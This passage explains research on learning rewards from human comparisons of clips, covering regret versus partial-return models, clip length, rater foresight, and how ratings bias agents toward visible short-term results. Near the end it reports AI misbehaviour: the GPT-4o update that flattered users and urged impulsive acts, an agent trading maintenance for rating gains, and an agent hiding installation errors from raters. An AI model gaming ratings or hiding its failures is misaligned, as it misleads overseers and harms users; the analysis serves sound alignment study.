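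Learned advantages are never exact, however. The scores have no natural zero, so the best action in a state may end up with a score of 0.1 or −0.1 instead of 0. This would not matter if the agent chose the highest-scoring action in each state. But a reinforcement learning algorithm adds the scores up, and small errors accumulate wherever the agent can go around a loop. If the steps of a loop average 0.1, a delivery van can earn points forever by driving around it. With γ = 0.99, the discounted total is 10 points, which may be more than the van loses by never delivering anything. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will score higher by finishing, even in a task where it should keep going.

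The 2023 study tested this prediction in 1,080 training runs on small grids. In 75 of them, treating the advantages as rewards performed differently from choosing the highest-scoring action. The sign of the best loop's total, together with whether the task was worth ending, correctly predicted which method did better in 73 of the 75. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal.

A partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of a task and fix the reward for the time afterward at 0, which gives the scores a reference point. In the delivery study, the partial-return model succeeded only with such clips. Without them, it scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1, while the regret model scored 0.999. The remedy assumes that raters place no value on the time after the end, which may be wrong if finishing one job frees the agent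 for another.

The same reasoning applies to language models. Raters compare single replies, and developers then train the model to maximize the score of each reply as if the conversation ended there, which amounts to setting γ to 0. If the score is a reward, ignoring later replies is hard to justify, because a clarifying question may have little value by itself but improve the rest of the conversation. If the score is an advantage, it already includes the effect on the rest of the conversation, so ignoring later scores does no harm. Knox and colleagues consider the advantage interpretation more consistent. They did not test it on people who rate language models, and all the preferences in their 2023 experiments came from a program with access to the true regret.

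### Whose foresight the agent learns

Under the partial return model, raters judge only what happens within each clip, and the agent has to learn to look ahead. Under the regret model, their choices already reflect what they expect to happen afterward, and the agent learns from those judgments. If the regret model is right, it weakens the argument that a rater can teach an agent to avoid a consequence without foreseeing it.

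Suppose the decision that raises sales now but drives customers away next year gains 2 points immediately and loses 5 a year later. If the agent declines, it neither gains nor loses points. By the time the customers leave, the agent can do nothing to keep them. The table shows the scores that three raters would teach the agent.

| How the rater judges | Decision | Customers leave a year later | Total | Total for declining |
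|---|---|---|---|---|
| By what happens in each clip | 2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| By regret, and foresees the loss | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| By regret, and does not foresee the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The first rater needs no foresight, but the agent needs a horizon of more than a year to connect the loss to the decision. The second rater penalizes the decision when the agent makes it, so even an agent with a horizon of a few seconds learns to decline.

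With the third rater, the agent learns to make the harmful decision, and the clip from a year later doesn't correct the mistake. The rater sees the customers leave but also sees that the agent is now handling the situation as well as anyone could, so the clip has no regret. Raising the agent's discount factor would not help, because the later scores contain no penalty for the earlier decision, and the agent can't learn to avoid consequences that its rater doesn't foresee.

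Real raters probably fall somewhere between partial return and regret. If they weighed a company's affairs as people weighed the positions of the delivery van, they would allow for a bad start only about half as much as regret does. The clip of the departing customers would then score about −2.4, compared with −5 under partial return and 0 under regret. If they had also failed to foresee the loss and given the decision 2 points, the total would be slightly negative, barely enough to deter the agent. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such weights for decisions whose effects take a year to appear.

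The forecast model has a similar limit. Anything that happens after a clip enters the score only through F, so a consequence the rater doesn't expect can't count for or against the actions in that clip. It can still count in a later clip that shows it, because the forecast model doesn't adjust the score for a bad starting position. But it then counts toward the actions in the later clip, and connecting it to the original decision is again a credit assignment problem. A later section covers how well people forecast.

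### What each formula requires of the rater

The regret model assumes that raters recognize the best behavior when they see it. Knox and colleagues acknowledge in their 2022 paper that this becomes less true as raters know less about a task. *SP3O* goes further, arguing that a person who doesn't know the optimal policy cannot meaningfully estimate regret. For example, a weak chess player watching AlphaZero give up a piece may well mistake the move for a blunder. The player would then assign high regret to one of the best moves in the game, and an agent that learned from such judgments would stop making those moves.

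*SP3O* makes the rater's task easier by requiring an estimate only of how the current agent will continue. If a robot is moving toward its goal, the rater can assume that it will keep going, without knowing the fastest route. The forecast also depends on the agent's weaknesses. For example, giving up a piece may be correct only if the player can follow up on it. Regret gives the move the same credit whether or not the player can do so, because it is calculated as if play were perfect after the clip ends.

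To forecast what happens after a clip ends, a rater has to know the agent's policy, and a clip of one or two seconds reveals little of it. A robot that is walking steadily may be about to fall the way it has a hundred times before, but a rater who has seen only this clip can't know that. The policy also changes during training. *SP3O* therefore collects new comparisons whenever it replaces the policy that produces the clips, but raters then have to learn what to expect from each new version. A rater who has watched many clips of a capable agent may also trust it to recover from a hopeless situation.

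Regret is also difficult for the training program to calculate, because the calculation requires the best possible policy for the reward function being learned, and that policy changes with every adjustment. Knox and colleagues prepared a collection of policies in advance, 70 for the delivery game, and used the best of these as an approximation so that they didn't have to solve for the best possible policy from scratch each time. They acknowledge that finding a suitable collection may be hard in complex tasks.

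Choosing either formula is risky because raters may be using the other. In simulations with 100 versions of the delivery game, preferences were generated with one formula and learned from with the other. Learning with partial return from regret-based preferences worked better than learning with regret from preferences based on partial return. A developer who is unsure how raters judge therefore has some reason to keep partial return, the standard formula, even though regret did best when the preferences were based on regret.

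### Teaching raters to fit the formula

Instead of fitting the formula to the raters, a developer can try to change how the raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this with the delivery game. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the general name for this kind of training.

The first was to display each clip's partial return or regret next to it. This requires knowing the true reward, so it mainly shows how much raters can be influenced. The second was to teach raters to calculate one of the two quantities, using practice pairs and feedback, and then have them rate clips without seeing any numbers. The third changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some raters read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which points toward partial return,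 and others read "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which points toward regret.

The table gives the share of choices each formula predicted correctly, first for raters without this help and then for raters with it. Each group had about 40 people in the first experiment but only nine or ten in the others.

| Method | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
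| Training in the same game | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, rating another | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

When people chose without any help, their choices agreed with regret more often than with partial return in every experiment, by 7 to 15 percentage points. This supports the 2022 finding, but the results can't distinguish regret from a forecast that assumes the best possible play after the clip. Both clips in a pair started from the same state, so the starting value cancels out.

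Raters moved toward partial return in all four experiments. Moving them toward regret was harder, partly because they were already closer to it. Training helped when they rated the game they had learned, but the effect disappeared in a new game about a spaceship. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that raters were tired. Those who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating and less confidence in their calculations than those who had learned partial return. But they agreed more with the rule they were taught, rating it 6.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.8 for partial return. People seem to find regret more sensible than partial return but harder to calculate.

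The wording of a question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels send the van to a random exit, the researchers asked raters "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider how each path had turned out, including the effects of luck. Instead, their choices shifted significantly toward regret, which doesn't account for luck.

Getting raters to follow a formula doesn't guarantee a better agent. Raters trained in partial return followed it much more closely than untrained ones, but the reward functions learned from their answers led to comparatively poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's identifiability problems. Raters trained in regret produced better reward functions than untrained raters, as did raters who read either reworded question.

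In the 2017 experiments, raters were told to judge only what happens in the clip. That instruction resembles the question about immediate outcomes, which raised agreement with partial return by about ten points but still left a third of the choices unexplained. When behavior has late consequences, raters who receive the instruction probably still use some of their own expectations, and the training program cannot separate the answers that contain those expectations from the ones that don't.

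Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose collecting the two kinds of judgment separately. Raters who judge outcomes can teach a program that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and raters who judge decisions can teach it that buying the ticket was a mistake. For the company that loses its customers, the first group would record the loss when it came, and the second would record what they thought of the decision at the time. The researchers leave to future work the algorithm that would learn from both.

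## How long a clip should be

A longer clip shows more of what follows an action, so the rater has to guess less. In the example of the car speeding toward the wall, one more second would have shown the crash. But longer clips take more time to watch, and the rater still gives only one answer per pair. For a walking robot, a second or two can be a good compromise. For an agent whose decisions take months to play out, a clip that showed the results would be too long for anyone to watch.

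### How much a rater needs to see

Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. This would favor very short clips if every frame took the same time to rate. But raters needed a while to understand the situation in even a short clip, and rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length only beyond a certain length. Up to that length, extra frames add information and almost no rating time, but further frames take up time that the rater could spend on another clip. The researchers therefore tried to choose the shortest length at which rating time was already growing linearly. They used 1.5 seconds for the robotics tasks, which was 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 1.7 seconds for Atari.

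Single frames did much worse than clips on the robotics tasks when the researchers tested them with 700 answers from the program that knew the true reward. The researchers concluded that matching the clips' results would have taken significantly more comparisons. The program doesn't have to interpret the picture, so the difference must come from how much information each answer provides. A person would also be unable to tell from a still picture which way a robot is moving.

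In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human answers got stuck on the first level. Agents trained on a program's answers about clips of the same length learned slowly but eventually came close to the level of an agent trained on the true score, so the clips may have contained enough information for a program but not for a person. The contractors had played the game for five minutes before rating clips, because short clips often don't make clear what a game is about. The contractors may also have disagreed with one another, which could explain part of the gap.

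Later researchers have chosen longer clips for similar reasons. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) asked people to rate single clips of Hopper, the one-legged robot that had learned the backflip. In their rating guide, falling over immediately was the worst behavior and several hops in a row was the best. Clips of 50 steps were too short to judge this, so the researchers allowed up to 200 of the maximum 1,000 steps in a full attempt. They kept to that limit because much longer clips tend to make it harder to learn a reward. In another task, where a robot arm has to reach a target and stay there, 50 steps covered the whole attempt. The 200-step limit was a practical choice, but it fits the sensible rule that a clip should be long enough to contain the behavior that separates good from bad.

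### Why a verdict on a long clip can teach less

If a rater understands every clip perfectly, the better choice between asking about a few long clips and many short ones depends on the kind of answer the rater gives, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers consider an agent that practices a task of H steps many times. Each step earns a reward between −r_max and r_max, but the agent can't see this reward. A program cuts every attempt into m clips of equal length, and the agent receives feedback on each one. They measure the agent's shortfall, which is how much less return it earns over all its attempts than the best policy would.

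In one version, the feedback is a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The chance of a thumbs up follows the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the partial return R of a single clip:

P(thumbs up) = 1 / (1 + exp(−R))

Du and colleagues prove an upper limit on the shortfall that contains the factor

exp(H r_max / (2m))

They also prove that, in the worst case, no learning algorithm can avoid a factor almost this large once the agent has practiced long enough. The table shows what this means for a task of 100 steps worth up to 1 point each, so H r_max = 100.

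| Clips per attempt (m) | Highest partial return of a clip | Chance of a thumbs up at that return | Factor in the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 73% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 99.995% | 148 |
| 1 | 100 | almost exactly 100% | 5 × 10²¹ |

The factor grows with clip length because the answers become too predictable. Suppose one policy earns 1 point per step and another earns 0.9. With clips of one step, the better policy gets a thumbs up 73.1 percent of the time and the other 71.1 percent. Several thousand answers are enough to detect that difference, and each attempt provides 100. With clips of ten steps, the better policy gets a thumbs down once in about 22,000 clips and the other once in about 8,100. With a single clip of 100 steps, both policies get a thumbs up every time, so the agent can't tell them apart. An agent can't lose more than the whole return of every attempt, so a factor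 of 5 × 10²¹ means in practice that it learns nothing.

In simulations with H = 100 and r_max = 0.5, the shortfall fell rapidly as the number of clips increased, and it was far larger with 1 clip than with 20.

In the other version, the feedback is a number, the clip's partial return plus some random noise. Cutting the attempt into more clips hardly helps here. The agent needs to know which policy has the highest total over a whole attempt, and if each step adds its own independent noise, the scores of 100 short clips add up to the same total, with the same noise, as one score for the whole attempt. Du and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic terms, each score covering less of the task offsets the gain from having more scores. In their simulations, the shortfall rose only slightly with clip length.

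*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to tasks with too many states to list one by one. The exponential factor still appears for thumbs up or down but not for numerical scores. Letting the algorithm choose where to cut each attempt does not substantially improve the paper's limit on the shortfall, which is lowest when all clips have the same length.

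For each clip, the limit contains a term that grows exponentially with the clip's length. With up to 1 point per step, two clips of 10 steps contribute about 44,000 to the sum of these terms. A clip of 5 steps and one of 15 contribute about 3.3 million, because lengthening one clip adds far more than shortening the other removes.

However, this calculation does not account for how people understand what they see. Du and colleagues suggest that someone rating a self-driving car could judge one maneuver at a time, such as passing through an intersection or parking. Maneuvers take different amounts of time, but a rater may find a complete parking maneuver easier to judge than half of one.

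### Do real raters behave like this?

The exponential factor depends on the assumption that raters become more certain as the total grows. A rater who watches an hour of decent driving would then be much surer of a thumbs up than one who watches a minute of it. If raters instead judge a clip's average quality, its length doesn't make them more certain. *SP3O* simulated raters this second way in its experiments when they compared whole trajectories, dividing the difference between two trajectories by the length of the task so that the raters became no more certain in longer tasks.

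Comparing two clips also reduces the problem, because only the difference between their partial returns matters. If two whole attempts earn 100 and 99 points, a rater picks the better one 73 percent of the time, which is far more informative than a certain thumbs up for each. If they earn 100 and 90, the rater almost always picks the better one, so the agent learns which attempt was better but very little about how much better. Long clips are therefore most useful in a comparison when they are close in quality.

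Numerical scores would avoid the exponential factor, but people may not be able to give the scores the theory assumes. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. In the study by Kharyal and colleagues, participants chose their own rating scales, used between 4 and 12 levels, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns. Such a rating gives more information than a thumbs up, but it is far from an exact sum with a little random noise. A person's errors over a long recording also seem unlikely to behave like independent noise at each step, since someone who overlooks a problem at the start may go on overlooking it.

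### What a short clip leaves to the rater's forecast

Du and colleagues assume in their theory that raters judge only what happens in the clip. If raters also consider what will happen afterward, very short clips are at a disadvantage, because most of the judgment then depends on their predictions.

*SP3O* analyzes this trade-off by modeling a clip's score as the discounted reward within the clip plus the rater's forecast of what follows. If the forecasts are perfect, clip length makes no difference to what the policy should learn. In that case, *SP3O* proves that, with suitably sampled clips from the current policy, the score gives the same direction for improving the policy as the return of the whole task. Even a one-step clip would be enough, because the forecast would account for everything after it.

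Real forecasts contain errors. Let L be the number of steps in a clip, N the total number of steps the rater watches before each update of the policy, and ν the largest possible error in a forecast. *SP3O* estimates the policy's average score from the clips and proves that, with probability 1 − δ, the error in this estimate is at most

(1 / (1 − γ)) × √(L ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) × ν

The term with the square root is the sampling error. It grows with clip length because the rater sees fewer clips in the same viewing time. The other term is the forecast error. The forecast begins at the last step of the clip, so its weight is γ^(L − 1). With longer clips, the forecast starts later and counts for less.

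Suppose γ is 0.99 and each step earns between 0 and 1 points, so the highest possible return is 100. Suppose also that forecasts can be wrong by up to 20 points. The table gives the limit on the error that holds with 95 percent probability.

| Steps watched per update | 1-step clips | 50-step clips | 200-step clips | 400-step clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 21.9 | 25.8 | 29.9 | 38.8 |
| 100,000 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
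| 1,000,000 | 20.2 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

With little viewing time, the sampling error is so large that the shortest clips have the lowest limit, even though they do nothing to reduce the forecast error. With more viewing time, longer clips become worthwhile. Watching more one-step clips can't bring their limit below 20.

*SP3O* tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged running robot, with runs of 1,000 steps. The tests covered clips of 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets, the largest 32 times the smallest. Averaged over 4,000 training runs per setting, the best clip length rose steadily with the budget, as the formula predicts.

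They also tested their method, *SP3O*, with clips of 5, 20 or 50 steps against three methods that compare whole trajectories: Online DPO, P3O and ZPG. The simulated rater received the same number of steps per update for *SP3O*, Online DPO and P3O, but little more than half as many for ZPG. The table shows how the average reward per step changed as the tasks became longer.

| Robot | SP3O, with clips | Online DPO | P3O | ZPG |
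|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | improved | improved | unchanged | declined |
| HalfCheetah | unchanged | declined | unchanged | declined |
| Swimmer | improved | declined | declined | declined |

In the longest tasks, *SP3O* did best on all three robots with at least one of its clip lengths. Some of this advantage may be due to other differences between the algorithms. The fairest comparison is with P3O, which *SP3O* adapts to work with clips. As the tasks became longer, P3O's performance held steady on two of the robots and declined only on Swimmer.

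An experiment in making a language model's writing less toxic gave a similar result. A toxicity-scoring program compared single sentences for SP3O and complete passages for P3O and Online DPO. As passage length increased from 64 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), SP3O needed fewer training steps to reduce toxicity, while the other two methods needed more. But toxicity suits short clips particularly well, because an insult is usually recognizable within a single sentence, whereas a misleading argument may become apparent only over several paragraphs.

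None of these experiments used human raters. In the robotics tasks, a program chose between clips according to the true reward. Its "forecast" for each clip was the reward the robot actually earned in the rest of the run, counted equally far ahead for both clips. These forecasts could differ from the average outcome because of luck, but they never left out a consequence. The results show that short clips can work well when the rater has access to what happens next, but not that they work when a person has to guess it.

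The simulated raters also gave far more answers than people could be expected to give. The program answered 50 times about every pair so that the algorithm could estimate how likely each choice was and, from that, the size of the difference. With runs of 1,000 steps and clips of 20 steps, this comes to about 11 million answers over the 100 updates of one training run. In 2017, the robotics tasks needed 700 human comparisons. *SP3O* acknowledges that the method suits only situations where feedback is easy to get, and suggests using rules or an AI judge instead of people.

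### Comparing whole trajectories

If the clip is the whole trajectory, raters don't need to forecast anything, because the task is over. It also matters less which preference model describes their choices. Knox and colleagues show that regret and partial return predict the same choice when chance plays no part and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Both trajectories then have the same starting-state value and zero value after the end, so only the rewards along the way determine the predicted choice.

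*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses this as an argument for whole trajectories. Its experiments used simulated raters that were meant to choose as people would. Comparing short clips by their total rewards would have produced choices that don't match human judgments. Regret would have been a better basis, but calculating it took too much computation in these tasks. With whole trajectories that began and ended in the same state, the researchers could compare total rewards instead.

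These trajectories were long. Setting lockdown rules during a pandemic took 192 steps, controlling self-driving cars as they merged onto a highway took 300, and giving insulin to a simulated patient took 5,760. A single answer about 5,760 steps gives very little information about which doses were right, and the researchers suspect that this kind of problem caused some of the variation in their results.

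Their argument is about how to simulate raters realistically and does not show that people could do the same job. To answer one question about the insulin task, a person would have to read and weigh two complete treatment records. A treatment record also ends only because the simulation does. A real patient lives on, so even a rater who has seen all 5,760 steps may have to think about what comes next.

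### When consequences take a year

The formula from *SP3O* can also be applied to a much longer horizon. Suppose an agent takes one step per second and has an effective horizon of one year, or 31,536,000 steps. Then γ is 1 − 1/31,536,000, or about 0.99999997.

A clip of two seconds contains two steps, so the forecast error has a weight of γ, which is 99.999997 percent. Watching the clip has reduced the possible error by about one part in 32 million. To halve the error, γ^(L−1) has to equal one half:

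L − 1 = ln 2 / −ln γ ≈ 21.9 million steps ≈ 253 days

Reducing it to a tenth would take a clip of about 840 days.

The formula also gives the number of clips a rater would have to watch. To keep the sampling error below a tenth of the highest possible return with 95 percent probability, the rater needs about 369 clips, whatever their length. Each update of the policy would then require 12 minutes of video with two-second clips, or 256 years with 253-day clips. Short clips therefore let the rater remove the sampling error quickly, but they barely reduce the forecast error. If raters can misjudge the future by a fifth of the highest possible return, nearly all of that error may remain after 12 minutes, and another thousand hours would not reduce it.

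These figures depend on several assumptions, some of which are too pessimistic. The formula gives a worst case in which all the forecasts may be wrong in the same direction. If raters make independent mistakes, some too hopeful and some too gloomy, most of the error averages out over many clips. An error that is the same for every clip does no harm, because it cancels out when the algorithm compares two of them. Errors do harm when they depend on what the agent does. For example, if most raters fail to see that a way of raising sales will drive customers away, they will consistently favor it, and adding more raters won't help.

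The formula also assumes that forecasts can be as wrong after a long clip as after a short one. But a rater who watches an agent for an hour may learn how it usually handles complaints and predict its behavior much better. *SP3O* suggests that raters can learn what to expect from the clips they watch. Sometimes a clip only has to last until the outcome is clear. If a customer always decides within a week whether to renew a contract, an eight-day clip will show the decision, even if the agent's horizon is a year.

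Other assumptions are too optimistic. The formula assumes that the rater weighs every reward in the clip correctly, whether it lasts two seconds or eight months. It also leaves out the time needed to produce clips. The proof requires clips from the current policy, so the agent would have to act for 253 days before each update. At that rate, the 100 updates in the robotics experiments would take about 69 years.

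The calculation would not apply to raters who judge only what happens within each clip, because they make no forecast that could be wrong.

The agent's developers cannot avoid the problem by using longer steps. If one step is a day instead of a second, γ becomes about 0.9973, and halving the forecast error takes 254 steps instead of 21.9 million, but those steps still cover 254 days. The reduction in error depends on how much of the effective horizon a clip covers, and halving the error always takes about 69 percent of that horizon.

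Longer steps can, however, save the rater's time if each step comes with a short summary. If a rater spends ten seconds reading a one-line summary of each day, a 254-day clip takes about 42 minutes, and 369 such clips take about 260 hours, which a small team could manage in a week or two. The agent still has to produce all that behavior, for instance by running 369 copies for 254 days each. The rater also depends on whoever writes the summaries. If the summary for a day reports higher sales but leaves out the complaints, the rater will learn no more about the customers than they would from two seconds of video.

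## What raters fail to foresee, and the pull toward quick results

When a clip covers only a tiny part of an agent's horizon, a rating depends mostly on the rater's forecast. The examples in the previous section only assumed that a forecast could be wrong by a fifth of the highest possible return. Some evidence about how accurate real forecasts are comes from AI judges that predict which of two approaches will work, and from people who watch a short recording of someone and then predict how that person will do.

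### How well AI judges predict what will work

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, tested foresight with Taste-Bench, a set of 502 questions about decisions that AI agents faced in software engineering and machine-learning research. Each question stops the record of an agent's work at a fork, where the agent could go in either of two directions. An AI judge reads the task, the work so far and a short description of each direction, then picks one. The judge can't see what happened next, but the researchers can, so they know which direction turned out better.

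In one question, an agent has to repair a language model with a damaged table of word representations. It can retrain the table or look for a single factor that scales its numbers back to the right size. The attempt that retrained the table reduced the model's prediction error from about 10.5 to 7.4, while the one that looked for a factor reduced it only to 10.1.

The researchers found the forks in about 3,800 recorded runs. Some forks are points where two attempts at the same task diverged, with one succeeding and the other failing. Others come from a single run in which an agent tried one approach, clearly failed, and finished the task another way. For these, the researchers set the question at the moment before the agent chose the approach that failed.

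A language model proposed 4,657 candidate forks and rejected most of them for lack of clean evidence. Four other models then checked the rest. The researchers dropped a question if all four could pick the right answer from the wording of the options alone, or if any of them disagreed with the answer after reading the full record. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 questions. Once they knew the outcomes, they agreed with the recorded answer in 170 of the 172 judgments where they had a clear preference.

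Language models often pick an option because of its position, so each judge answers every question twice, with the options in both orders, and gets credit only if both answers are right. Random guessing therefore scores 25 percent on average (½ × ½), and always picking the first option scores 0.

The best of the 14 models in the study, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7 percent. Scores depended strongly on how far ahead a judge would have to see before the better direction became clear:

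| What makes the better direction clear | Questions | Average score of 14 models |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive fact already in the record | 158 | 62.3% |
| Hints already in the record | 219 | 42.9% |
| The agent's next observation | 56 | 31.5% |
| Further work | 69 | 21.0% |

The average score fell to about the level of guessing on those 69 "further work" questions, even though a quick check, such as running one test, would have settled 56 of them. Only 13 required substantial later work.

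However, the judges were probably not guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer with the options in either order on 448 of the 502 questions, and on 156 of those it was wrong both times. When it misjudged a fork, it usually chose the worse direction both times, so averaging more of its answers would not remove the error.

We can't use Taste-Bench to estimate how often this happens in ordinary work, because its questions are unusually misleading. Many come from decisions that a similar agent got wrong, and the filter removed questions with obvious answers. The horizon levels are also imperfect. Another language model assigned them, and it may have set some too late because it missed evidence in the record.

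More reasoning made little difference to accuracy. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy changed by −0.2 percentage points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by +2.2, both within the margin of error. The models already reasoned longest about the questions that needed further work, which were also the ones they got wrong most often. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the deciding evidence wasn't available yet.

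Training on past outcomes helped. The researchers gave one copy of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, each question with its correct answer, and this teacher wrote out reasoning that led to that answer. A second copy, the student, saw only the question and learned to reproduce the teacher's reasoning. On software tasks outside its training data, the student scored 47.9 percent, up from 30.0 percent before training.

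The student's choices were also useful as advice. An agent given them on 41 new software tasks succeeded 33.7 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent without advice and 39.0 percent with advice that was always right. But the forks came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the agent also learned from the advice which decisions lay ahead, which nobody would know for a new project. Learning foresight this way also takes many finished examples, which are much harder to collect when each project lasts for years.

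### What people can tell from a short clip

Psychologists call a short sample of behavior a thin slice. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results from studies in which people observed someone for less than five minutes and predicted an outcome in social or clinical psychology. The overall correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If predictions and outcomes both follow a bell curve, someone using these predictions would pick the person with the better outcome from a pair about 63 percent of the time.

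Predictions based on less than half a minute of watching did not differ significantly in accuracy from those based on four or five minutes.

In *Half a Minute* (1993), Ambady and Rosenthal showed strangers 30 seconds of silent clips of each college teacher. The strangers' overall impressions correlated at 0.76 with the ratings the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester. Ambady told Harvard Magazine that the result was a total surprise.

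This is consistent with the finding that longer clips reduce the forecast error. Half a minute and five minutes are both tiny fractions of a semester, so the *SP3O* formula would also predict almost no difference between them. The strangers probably saw a stable manner. A teacher who is lively for half a minute is likely to be lively in most classes, and a short clip can predict whatever depends on that. A clip is much less useful for predicting the consequences of a single decision, such as signing a bad contract, because a person can sign good and bad contracts in the same manner.

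The outcome in the teacher study was also an opinion. Students may like a lively teacher for the same reason the strangers did, whether or not they learn more in that class. For an agent that runs a company, the equivalent would be predicting next year's ratings rather than results.

Nobody had trained these teachers to do well in the clips, either. If a college promoted teachers based on silent 30-second clips, they would practice smiling and gesturing, and the clips would soon reveal less about the rest of the semester. An agent that learns from ratings of its clips faces this kind of pressure at every update.

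### How ratings shift effort toward visible results

Suppose an agent has 25 hours a week to run a workshop. It can spend them on sales, on maintenance or on nothing useful. With s hours of sales work and m hours of maintenance, the week is worth

worth = 3√s + 4√m

to the owner. The square roots mean that each additional hour of one kind of work adds less than the hour before. Sales appear in the clips right away, but a neglected machine doesn't break down until the following year. Raters who don't think of this judge the week by 3√s alone.

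| | Sales | Maintenance | Idle | Rating | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 h | 9 h | 12 h | 6 | 18 |
| Partway through training | 16 h | 9 h | 0 h | 12 | 24 |
| After training | 25 h | 0 h | 0 h | 15 | 15 |
| Best for the owner | 9 h | 16 h | 0 h | 9 | 25 |

At first, the agent learns to fill its idle hours with sales work, which raises its rating and helps the workshop. Once no idle hours are left, it can raise its rating further only by taking time from maintenance. The rating goes from 12 to 15 while the worth of the week drops from 24 to 15, less than before training began. This can happen without the agent intending any harm, because training strengthens whatever raises the rating, and an hour of maintenance uses up time without raising it.

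The same process favors decisions whose harms come late, such as one that raises sales now but eventually drives customers away. The rating omits those harms, just as it omits the benefits of maintenance.

Raters can prevent this if they see the maintenance log and know what neglect leads to. A later clip of the broken machine can also correct the agent if raters judge outcomes and the agent's horizon is long enough to link the breakdown to the neglect. Both remedies become less reliable as the delay between neglect and breakdown grows.

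The torque penalty that Christiano and colleagues dropped from their robotics tasks discouraged strain on the joints, which raters could not see. Strain doesn't wear out a simulated robot, but on a real one, two ways of walking that look alike could cause very different amounts of wear, and raters would have no reason to prefer the gentler one. The 2017 experiments don't show whether human ratings made the robots move more roughly.

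A clearer example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT within days in April 2025 because it had made the model too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior.

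In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said its mistake was that "we focused too much on short-term feedback." It announced that it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Testing before the release had the same weakness as the training. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with their response even though some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. A thumbs-up records how an answer seems to someone who has just read it, so it can't show whether an impulsive decision will look foolish a month later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people often revised their ratings of a language model's answers after acting on them. Still, the GPT-4o case does not isolate the bias, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI's accounts do not separate their effects.

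A few misread reactions can ruin an agent that learns from its users every day. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) tested a small language model with simulated users, some of whom gave up on a failed task but thanked the model warmly before leaving. A program that interpreted their reactions sometimes counted this as a success, and the model trained on these mistaken labels at night. In three of five runs, one to three such mistakes on the first night brought the model's exam score down to 3 or less, and it never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 of a model that learned from the true outcomes. Waiting for at least five lessons before each training session, and counting each lesson only once, reduced collapses to two in five runs.

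### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) mathematically models raters who observe only some of the events. The raters form a belief about the rest and judge by the return they expect under that belief. With enough comparisons, standard training finds the policy with the highest estimated return, which may not have the highest true return.

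An estimate can be too high or too low. Let E⁺ be a policy's average overestimation and E⁻ its average underestimation. Then

estimated return = true return + E⁺ − E⁻

Suppose the policy that looks best to raters has a higher estimated return than the policy that really is best, but a lower true return. Its E⁺ − E⁻ must then be larger, so it must have a larger E⁺ (more overestimation), a smaller E⁻ (less underestimation), or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent sacrifices real value to make its good work visible. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

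Their main example of deceptive inflation is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6 points and failure −4, so an attempt that leaves error messages visible averages 1 point. Hiding the errors subtracts another point whether or not the installation succeeds, because later problems become harder to diagnose, so an attempt with hidden errors averages 0.

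The rater can't see from a successful installation whether the agent would have hidden an error, and gives it 6 points. When the log contains no message at all, the rater believes with probability p that the agent hid a failure, worth −5, and otherwise that it never tried, worth 0. The estimated return of hiding errors is

½ × 6 + ½ × (−5p) = 3 − 2.5p

This is more than the honest attempt's 1 point unless p is at least 0.8, so any rater who is less than 80 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure will teach the agent to hide its errors. These numbers are illustrative, but when Lang and colleagues simulated their own version, the agent switched behavior exactly where their formula predicted.

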